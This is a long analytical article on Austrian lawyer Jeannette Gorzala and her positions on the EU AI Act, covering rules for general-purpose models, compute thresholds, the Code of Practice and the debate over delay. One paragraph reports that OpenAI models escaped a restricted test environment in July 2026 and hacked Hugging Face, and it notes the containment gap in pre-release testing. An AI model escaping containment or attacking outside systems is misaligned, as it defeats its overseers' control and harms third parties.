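# Jeannette Gorzala on implementing the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

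## Who Jeannette Gorzala is and what the AI Act regulates

Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian business lawyer who works on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). She has advised companies on the Act, spoken for AI companies as vice-president of the European AI Forum (EAIF), a Brussels-based association, and served as deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board, the expert body that advises the Austrian government. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

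### Career and posts

Gorzala studied international business administration and law. In a 2024 WomenTech Network interview, *Jeannette Gorzala, Vice President at European AI Forum*, she said she moved from investment banking to management consulting and then to law. Her interest in AI grew out of helping technology companies set up their business models and enter new markets, she said. Her profiles agree that she has "more than 15 years" of experience but differ on where she gained it. The conference organiser UNLEASH says it was all in corporate law, mergers and acquisitions (M&A) and digital law. *AI Expert*innenpool Überblick*, a September 2024 Stadt Wien brochure on ten experts who advise the city of Vienna, lists experience at both law firms and investment banks.

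She founded go_legal, a law firm for business law and new technologies, and ACT.AI.NOW, a training platform that helps organisations build AI literacy (the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its opportunities and risks) and set internal rules for using it. Her profiles don't give founding years, but both businesses existed by 2024, when European Forum Alpbach's *Jeannette Gorzala*, a speaker page for the annual conference in Tyrol, introduced her as chief executive of ACT.AI.NOW and as someone who had advised Fortune 500 companies and public institutions.

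Gorzala was vice-president of EAIF in February 2024, according to WAICF's *Jeannette Gorzala*, a speaker page for an AI trade fair in Cannes. UNLEASH's profile, online by July 2024, and the Vienna brochure of that September also list her as chief policy officer of the think tank AI Austria and deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board. The Austrian government presented that board on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). The government site Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective* lists eleven members, mostly from universities and research bodies, with Gorzala representing AI Austria. Horst Bischof of Graz University of Technology signed as chair when the board issued a joint recommendation with FORWIT, Austria's council for research and innovation.

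By 2026 Gorzala was no longer vice-president of the EAIF, but she was probably still deputy chair of the Advisory Board. The EAIF elected a new executive board in the summer of 2025, and the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025) lists Chloé Plédel and Piotr Mieczkowski as vice-presidents, but not Gorzala. The last dated record of her post at AI Austria is the Vienna brochure. SwissCognitive's *Jeannette Gorzala*, a profile still online in March 2026, lists her as running both businesses, serving as deputy chair of the Austrian board and sitting on working groups of the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. The profile is undated and could be out of date. The Advisory Board was still active in December 2025, when RTR (2025), the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator that supports it, described its role in a presentation.

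### The European AI Forum and its 2,000 members

The EAIF is an association of associations. According to the Netherlands AI Coalition, which counts itself among the initiators, it started in June 2020 as a conference at the end of each Council presidency, the six-month turn in which one member state chairs the meetings of EU governments. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, also claims the initiative in its *European Policy* and says the goal is a European AI industry that can compete with the United States and China. The network later became a formal organisation. b2match's *European AI Ecosystem Network Partner*, a profile from January 2026, dates its founding to 2023 and describes it as a non-profit with no party or government ties.

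In August 2025, the European AI Forum (EAIF) had ten full members: the national organisations of Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden (European AI Forum press release, 2025). Associations from Albania, Georgia and Serbia had associate status. AI Austria is the Austrian member, so Gorzala's work there and at the EAIF was within the same network.

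Several introductions of Gorzala, including the Vienna brochure, say she represented more than 2,000 AI companies or entrepreneurs. The European AI Forum (EAIF) reaches that figure through its member associations. Germany may well account for the largest share, since KI Bundesverband (2026) alone counts over 600 companies, while AI Sweden brought more than 160 partners. According to the Netherlands AI Coalition, the 2,000 include individual experts and other organisations as well as large and small firms. The EAIF describes its membership in much the same way in its statement on the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act.

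The number has also changed oddly. Gorzala's hosts in Cannes gave it as 2,000 in February 2024, and the EAIF still gave that figure in August 2025, after Sweden and the three associate members had joined. By January 2026 it was 3,000, though the number of countries was still thirteen. I read it as a round estimate of how many firms and people the network can reach. It doesn't measure how many companies had agreed to a given EAIF position.

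### Three capacities, three interests

As a lawyer and trainer, Gorzala earns money from the AI Act. According to UNLEASH, she prepares clients for it and coaches organisations in AI literacy, which the Act requires. The more companies believe they must prepare, and the harder they find the text, the more work go_legal and ACT.AI.NOW get. This gives her a reason to tell companies to start early and little reason to want the law repealed.

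The European AI Forum (EAIF) wants Europe to become an attractive place for AI entrepreneurs. Gorzala told the WomenTech Network that her task there was to raise these entrepreneurs' "concerns and needs", so that Europe would be an "innovation superpower" as well as a regulatory one. In November 2025, after she had left its leadership, the association used its *EAIF newsletter* (2025) to welcome the draft Digital Omnibus for its later deadlines and lighter burdens on smaller firms.

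The Advisory Board has a wider role: it advises politicians on technical, social and ethical questions and is meant to help Austria profit from AI. Its members have no vote on policy, but they have some stake in Austria appearing well prepared. In the Act's early days, Digital Austria was already calling the country "ready for the new regulation of AI".

Gorzala profits from complexity as a lawyer, but she was speaking for an association that wanted less of it, so it is hard to accuse her simply of self-interest. The capacity in which she made a statement still matters, because an EAIF position paper is evidence of what the association wanted and only weak evidence of what she thought.

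### Her part in the making of the Act

One interviewer has credited Gorzala with a "significant role" in developing the Act, which is more than the evidence supports. She told the WomenTech Network that she had spent four years on digital regulation, with a "significant focus on contributing to the formulation" of the Act, but this describes her effort rather than its results. Stadt Wien goes further and credits her with giving more than 2,000 European AI companies "a consolidated voice" ("eine konsolidierte Stimme" in the German) in the legislative process. However, its brochure is a short introduction to the city's own advisers, and the city notes that it used AI for the text.

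EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The Austrian government presented its Advisory Board four days later, and the Commission set up the AI Office only in 2024. Any influence Gorzala had on the agreement therefore did not come through her membership of that board or through the AI Office's working groups.

Her remaining involvement was through the EAIF, which put forward a proposal on general-purpose models in 2023, during the negotiations. This was a real part in the process, and an association with members in several large countries could expect to be heard. But none of these profiles mentions an article, an amendment or a negotiating position that changed because of her. The evidence shows little more than that she took part as an industry representative.

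### A product-safety law, sorted by risk

The AI Act takes its method from the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, puts the CE mark on it and answers to national inspectors afterwards. The Act applies mainly to providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. Providers have most of the duties.

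How heavy the duties are depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. They include social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added a ninth, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material, with December 2026 as its starting date.
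- **High risk.** These systems may go on the market, but only if they meet detailed requirements. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans, and AI safety components in transport or in robot-assisted surgery.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duty is openness. People must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, for instance, or that an image is a deepfake.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act adds next to nothing for them.

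The AI Act can class a system as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. For most systems on the list, the provider assesses compliance itself, without an outside inspection before the sale. Technical standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into steps an engineer can work through, and a company that follows an official standard may presume that it complies.

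### Separate rules for general-purpose models

Sorting by purpose works badly for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Large language models are the familiar example. The Commission's original 2021 draft didn't cover such models. Lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations, in a separate chapter alongside the four levels of risk.

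Every provider of a general-purpose model must, in principle, document the model for the authorities, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

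The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they meet these obligations.

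Suppose a start-up in Vienna builds a tool that ranks job applications, using a language model from a large American developer, and sells it to a supermarket chain. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements for such systems, although it did not train the model and cannot see much of what went into it. The supermarket chain is a deployer, so it has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell its workers about it. The developer and the start-up both have a financial stake in how the burden is divided between them, and many of the EAIF's members are in the start-up's position.

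### Who supervises, and from when

Supervision is split in the same way. The AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose models across the EU. National market surveillance authorities oversee AI systems and the companies that use them, so the start-up and the supermarket chain would both answer to an Austrian authority. But under the 2024 text, the AI Office can also supervise an AI system if the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on.

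Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies that breach the rules on AI systems, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Several advisory bodies with easily confused names work alongside these authorities. The European AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and is separate from the Austrian board on which Gorzala serves. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises on general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) reported that the EAIF is one of them. In Austria, companies can also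 turn to the AI Service Desk at RTR, whose job is to inform and advise under the law reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*.

The Act as passed in 2024 spread its duties over three years:

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans; the duty to ensure AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
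| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas and for openness about chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in already regulated products; duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The rules tied to the first two dates took effect on schedule. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems only days before most of them were due to apply.

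Gorzala has taken public positions on three disputed questions about the AI Act: how the EU should regulate general-purpose models, whether the Act holds European companies back and should therefore be delayed, and what companies and the Austrian state must do to make it work.

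## How general-purpose AI models should be regulated

In the autumn of 2023, a dispute over general-purpose AI models, which most people then called foundation models, put the whole AI Act at risk. The European Parliament had asked in June for binding duties on every provider of such a model, but several governments wanted almost none. Spain, which chaired the Council, had to find a compromise for the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.

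### Spain's three tiers and the EAIF's answer

Spain proposed three tiers of rules. Every foundation model would have to meet certain transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by computing power, would have additional duties. The third tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of business or private users.

The European AI Forum (EAIF) responded on 24 October 2023, the day of the trilogue, together with three AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The association's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts tiers in principle but rejects computing power as the basis for them. The association argued that computing power has no bearing on a model's risk, a fixed threshold would need constant updating, and companies could easily get around it. It also considered the proposed duties too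 vague to carry out and expected them to raise costs and delay products, but gave no figures.

The October statement has no named author. Gorzala was very probably vice-president of the European AI Forum at the time, since the association's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023) quoted her under that title on 10 December. But the association also had a president, Daniel Abbou, and at least one other vice-president, Marloes Pomp, so the statement is evidence of a position she helped to represent but not that she wrote it.

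The EAIF wanted to sort models by openness:

- **All models.** Developers would document the model, its training and fine-tuning data, its known risks, its test results and its environmental impact. They would also record how to replicate it, including the training code and settings. They would do their own red-teaming, which means attacking a model deliberately to find its weaknesses, and they would cooperate with the authorities when an alert came in.
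- **Open models.** A developer that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties.
- **Closed models.** Before release, outside testers vetted by the AI Office would attack the model, and the developer would send the Office the results. The developer would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release, independent auditors would check compliance regularly. Companies building on the model would receive the risk documentation and the guide.

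The reasoning is that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models properly, mainly because of secrecy. Publication would let outsiders find the risks, while closed models would need official inspectors. The idea is coherent, but the definition of "open" has a large loophole. Developers would publish "subject to" intellectual property rights and business secrets, and companies often treat training data as a business secret. The same statement criticizes "open-washing", the practice of presenting models as more open than they are, but its own definition would have encouraged more of it.

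### The rival positions

The October trilogue seemed at first to bring a deal. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and a tiered approach looked likely, with the strictest duties falling mainly on large non-European providers. The talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy objected.

In a joint paper, the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Developers would write model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and they didn't want to impose "un-tested norms". There would be no sanctions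 at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that sanctions could follow only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment. A parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. If that is right, Aleph Alpha was pushing for voluntary codes within weeks of signing a statement that called for outside testing and audits of closed models.

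KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association), the EAIF's German member, also departed from the EAIF's position. In its statement of 30 November, it sided with the three governments and asked negotiators to regulate high-risk applications instead of models (German AI Association, 2023). Like the EAIF, it disliked compute thresholds, but it opposed singling out any group of models as a "systemic risk" without clear criteria. It did want model developers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models, which included many of its members. The association argued that without this information, these companies would have to pay for expensive workarounds or carry a liability they could not manage.

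Supporters of binding duties made a similar point about costs. According to Verfassungsblog, self-regulation would move compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public bodies. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, found the same split within industry. Mistral warned about the burden of requirements for foundation models, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted them. An association like the EAIF, with both kinds of company in its network, was unlikely to satisfy all of them.

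The researchers at Stanford also estimated the cost of disclosure. Of sixteen items for a public report on a model, they judged thirteen to have minimal cost because developers already know the answers. Only the data sources, the data summary and the account of risks would involve "some cost". The estimate is informal and leaves out legal fees, a serious gap for a small company worried about copyright claims. Still, it makes the general complaint about documentation look weak, and nobody making that complaint had offered anything as specific.

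### Does training compute measure anything?

The EAIF claims in its statement that computing power has no correlation with capability, except that a model with more of it may be "large". This is wrong, and part of the argument confuses the speed of computation with its total amount. The association defined FLOPS as floating-point operations *per second*, which measures how fast hardware runs, whereas a training threshold counts the *total* number of operations. For example, 1,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second reach 10^25 operations after about 290 days. Ten thousand such chips reach the same total in about 29 days.

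There was good evidence by then that total training compute matters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute increases, provided that model size and data grow suitably too. But a better training method can also produce a stronger model without more compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models with roughly equal compute budgets. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), clearly beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher because it had learned from much more text.

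The association was more convincing when it argued that a model's size does not measure its risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), written from the opposite side of the dispute, makes the same point. A large model may be safer because its developer took more care, and someone with bad intentions can do plenty of harm with an average one. AlgorithmWatch wanted criteria that describe a model's effect on society. Stanford CRFM suggested counting customers, users or the high-risk systems built on a model. But such counts identify a widely used model only after it has spread, whereas a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts.

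The usual estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to correct itself afterwards.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

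### What the Act did with these ideas

Negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 to keep the compute threshold. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, some governments disliked the result enough to discuss reopening the talks. The member states' ambassadors eventually approved it.

The rules are in Articles 51 to 55. The threshold in Article 51 creates only a presumption. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. One criterion is market impact, which is presumed to be high once a model has reached 10,000 registered business users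 in the EU, so Spain's tier for widely used systems survived in part. Article 53 sets duties for all providers, and Article 55 sets duties for those whose models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

| | EAIF proposal, October 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the heavier duties | The model is closed | The model poses systemic risk |
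| Technical documentation | All models | All models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Red-teaming | Internal for all; by outside testers for closed models | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Regular independent audits | Closed models | None for all closed models as such |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Not among the proposed duties | All models |
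| Open models with systemic risk | Nothing beyond the general duties | The same duties as closed ones |

The EAIF's proposals and the Act differ most on very large open models. If a developer published the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, the EAIF would have asked only for documentation, internal red-teaming and cooperation with the authorities. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer would have all the extra duties for such models. RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper for the negotiations, had asked for this approach, with compute thresholds for the most advanced models and no exemption for open source.

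I think the Act's position is stronger. Openness makes it easier for outsiders to find a dangerous capability, but it doesn't remove the capability, and a developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The EAIF's plan would have been stricter than the Act for small closed developers. A start-up might train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and keep it private because the model is its only product. Training would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one fiftieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model would normally still count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which use 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit, so the start-up would have the Act's basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content. The EAIF's plan would also have required outside testing before release, a risk management system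 and regular audits.

Nobody seems to have worked out what that would cost. Stanford CRFM proposed external audits only for its high-impact tier, where it expected the burden to be small compared with the cost of building the model. That reasoning fails for a cheap model, because the audit doesn't get proportionally cheaper. The start-up could have avoided these duties by publishing its model, but then it would have given away its product. The proposal was odd coming from an association worried about red tape for young companies.

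In 2023, the European AI Forum (EAIF) wanted every open model to come with documentation. In October 2025, after Gorzala had left the association's leadership, its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) called for the EU to exempt non-commercial open-source development from all of the Act's provider duties and place responsibility on the companies that use such models commercially.

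### Gorzala's own view of the two tiers

Gorzala gave her own opinion soon after the December deal in *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated interview on the website of the Austrian company Schrack Seconet. Asked whether two tiers for large language models were a good solution, she replied that "we still know far too little about these new models", partly for scientific reasons and partly because providers weren't very open about them. She thought the Act dealt with this "very well" through the duties to document models and pass information on, and that people could later use the information to see where rules could reduce the risk.

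She was less happy with the threshold. She called sorting models by FLOP "critical", probably meaning questionable, as the German *kritisch* can, and said such a number was "easy to circumvent". She added that further implementing rules would follow.

Both points also appear in the EAIF's October statement. But Gorzala didn't repeat its claim that compute and capability are unrelated, or reject a separate class for systemic risk. In the December press release, EAIF president Abbou said the European AI Forum was "still critical" of that separation. Gorzala was more positive in the same release, calling the inclusion of several EAIF recommendations "a gratifying achievement" without naming any. Documentation for general-purpose models may have been one of them, but Parliament and Spain had also wanted transparency duties, and even the three governments had offered model cards.

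It is unknown whether she personally favoured sorting models by openness. In the interview she named open source as one of Europe's opportunities, and WAICF lists a keynote by her on 8 February 2024 titled "Is an open-source community around AI possible?", but we can't tell from either what duties she thought open models should have.

Her worry about circumvention was reasonable, though the Act leaves less room for it than her short answer suggests. A developer could stop training just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one. The Act's recitals partly address this by including the compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data in the total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold. Compute that a model uses after training, while it works on an answer, is a harder problem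 because it can make the model much more capable without counting towards the total. The Commission then has to notice the model and make a case for designating it, which takes staff and time.

### From vague duties to a Code of Practice

In 2023, the EAIF complained that nobody could tell how to carry out the proposed duties. The Act left this problem largely to a Code of Practice. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thirteen independent experts drew up the code, with four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures against it, and governance. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). CEPIC, a picture industry association, cites AI Office figures of more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings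 and over 1,600 written responses.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) describes a debate overshadowed by conflicting interests and growing political pressure.

Gorzala may have been among the participants. SwissCognitive describes her as a member of "the EU AI Office Working Groups", which could refer to the Code's four groups, but the profile doesn't mention the Code. She was not one of the thirteen experts. No public statement by her on the drafts or the final text has been found, and so many people took part that membership alone would be little evidence of influence.

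The final Code has three chapters. According to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions to crawlers. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risk. They commit to writing a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable, testing their models against it and reporting the results to the AI Office.

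The Computer & Communications Industry Association said the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, thought providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for ignoring the code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

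Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Aleph Alpha also signed. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The main difference from what France, Germany and Italy had wanted is that the duties behind the voluntary Code are binding.

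Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, examining models, ordering corrections and imposing fines (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For now it prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss problems with a provider before taking formal steps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also cites a New York Times report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

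In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk's newsletter describes this as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, which Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. Regulating models based on compute or openness would not close this gap. The EAIF's 2023 plan would have brought in outside testers before release, but it had no rules for keeping a model contained during testing.

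## Whether the AI Act holds European companies back and should be delayed

On 16 April 2024, Gorzala told a forum on AI in business at the Austrian parliament that the AI Act could not be holding Europe back, because it did not exist yet. The European Parliament had approved the text a month earlier, but the member states still had to give their final consent. The transcript, the Austrian Parliament's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024), also records the other speakers' objections.

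### Behind before the Act existed

Gorzala had already said in her interview with Schrack Seconet that Europe had no major company in generative AI and that the Act could hardly be the reason.

On the panel she named the causes she thought mattered more. Researchers leave because Europe doesn't support them properly and is less forgiving of failure. Start-ups get too little capital. Europe also has few clusters of the chips that train large models, and those it has are scattered instead of pooled. When someone in the audience blamed missing fibre-optic cable in the countryside, she replied that chips, computing capacity and electricity were the bigger problem.

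Her remedies were support for start-ups, incentives for businesses to settle in Europe and easier immigration for skilled workers. She saw no sense in building "a Chat GPT for Europe" and preferred open-source models, models that combine text and images, and smaller models for industries with specific needs, such as finance and medicine. On the panel she described the market as "de facto an oligopoly" of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral is French, which fits poorly with her claim that Europe had no major player.

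Tristan Post, who teaches AI and entrepreneurship at the Technical University of Munich, agreed with her about specialised models. He criticised a Bavarian project to build a general language model, which he expected never to reach the market. He said Europe should build where it holds data that others can't get, such as German-language medical records.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* (Maslej et al.) confirms the investment gap she described, with $67.2 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2023, against $1.9 billion in Germany and $1.7 billion in France. The chronology also supports her, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act, and that first proposal did not cover general-purpose models.

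But in the interview she went further and said that "regulation is not the obstacle". That doesn't follow, because when European companies fell behind, they were already working under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a demanding digital law that had applied since May 2018.

### Her case for binding law

Gorzala began her argument for the Act with the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which she dated to 2018. She told the forum that people had suffered serious harm from AI despite the guidelines, including large financial losses. Not everyone follows voluntary recommendations, she argued, so the EU needed binding rules. The same reasoning counts against the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had wanted for foundation models.

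She gave no examples in that answer. One well-known European case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. The case only partly supports her, because the authority was already subject to binding privacy law. The Dutch regulator later fined it for breaking that law, but too late for the parents. Her argument shows that voluntary rules were not enough, but a binding law also needs a regulator that acts in time.

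She also defended the Act as a single set of rules for the whole EU market, which she expected to bring "significant relief" to developers and users of AI. This is plausible for an Austrian company that sells in ten countries if each would otherwise have passed a different law, but the Act is an extra burden compared with having no AI law.

Finally, she said the Act leaves room to experiment. It exempts research, allows companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions, and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a product under an authority's supervision.

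### The objections on the panel

Gorzala's remark about timing was a reply to Isabell Claus, managing director of thinkers.ai. Claus accepted rules for the riskiest uses, but complained that European debate turns quickly to caution and that entrepreneurs can't tell which risk category their product will fall into under the law or how that might change. She argued that in a market where size matters most, firms that hesitate lose revenue they won't get back.

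Claus also doubted that strict rules help European companies sell. She founded a cybersecurity business in 2011, and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance brought it customers. She expected the GDPR to bring in customers too, but it never produced any revenue for her.

Post, who spoke after Gorzala, thought AI should in principle be regulated, as cars are. As a warning, he said some medical technology companies, which he did not name, now sell products in the United States but not in Europe because European approval costs too much. The EU had noticed the problem too, and in March 2023 it extended the transition to its new medical device rules to 2027 and 2028, partly because it feared shortages.

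Gorzala's timing argument rules out blaming the Act for problems in the years before it existed, but it doesn't address Claus's and Post's worries about the years after. A law can also deter entrepreneurs before it applies, because they have to consider the rules that will be in force when their products are ready.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, found signs that the AI Act was holding some companies back. They interviewed companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, when the duties for high-risk systems were still ten months away. Some companies were already limiting or avoiding high-risk AI, even when that meant losing business. Others reported hesitant investors and customers. The results can't show how common such decisions are, because they come from only fifteen interviews and one workshop, with participants chosen for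 variety.

The same study also supports Gorzala's view that the Act isn't what mainly holds companies back, concluding that it "is not the main obstacle". Companies struggled most with the overlap between the Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and finance. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90%. Companies also welcomed a common European framework, much as Gorzala had predicted. The evidence is stronger because the German AI industry association supported the study and one of its board members co-wrote it, and industry had little to gain from playing down the Act's burden.

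However, medicine and finance, two of the fields in which she recommended building specialised models, contain many of the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Open-source models are also difficult to use in these fields. One small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how such models were trained, which made compliance extremely hard.

### What the rules might cost

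The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000 and verification €3,000 to €7,500. These would together add 5% to 9% to the system's cost.

A company without a quality management system, the set of written procedures for controlling design, testing and records, would pay far more. Laurer, Renda and Yeung estimate in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Many established manufacturers already have such a system, but the Viennese start-up that ranks job applications probably doesn't. If its annual revenue is €1 million, the lower setup estimate is 19% of that revenue, compared with 0.02% for a company with revenue of €1 billion.

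These are forecasts based on the first draft of the law. Nobody can measure the actual cost of full compliance until the duties apply.

Researchers have estimated the GDPR's effects on venture investment and apps. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. It estimated that the EU had about 18% fewer deals a week and that the average deal raised about 40% less. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

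Those large effects contradict the claim that regulation was no obstacle. Gorzala was wrong to leave regulation out, but she was right that the main causes of Europe's lag in AI lie elsewhere. As a rough test, 18% fewer deals with 40% less money in each would cut total investment by about half. Doubling Germany's 2023 AI investment to undo that loss gives $3.8 billion, which is still less than 6% of the American figure, and the United States has only about four times Germany's population.

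The GDPR's effects may not carry over to the AI Act, because the GDPR covers almost every business with customer data, while the Act's heavy duties fall on a much smaller group. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have been unable to handle personal data lawfully, and the GDPR was partly meant to stop such apps.

### The 2025 campaign for a pause

By summer 2025, the dispute had moved from whether the Act was a good idea to whether companies could comply on time. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so each company had to work out for itself what the law required.

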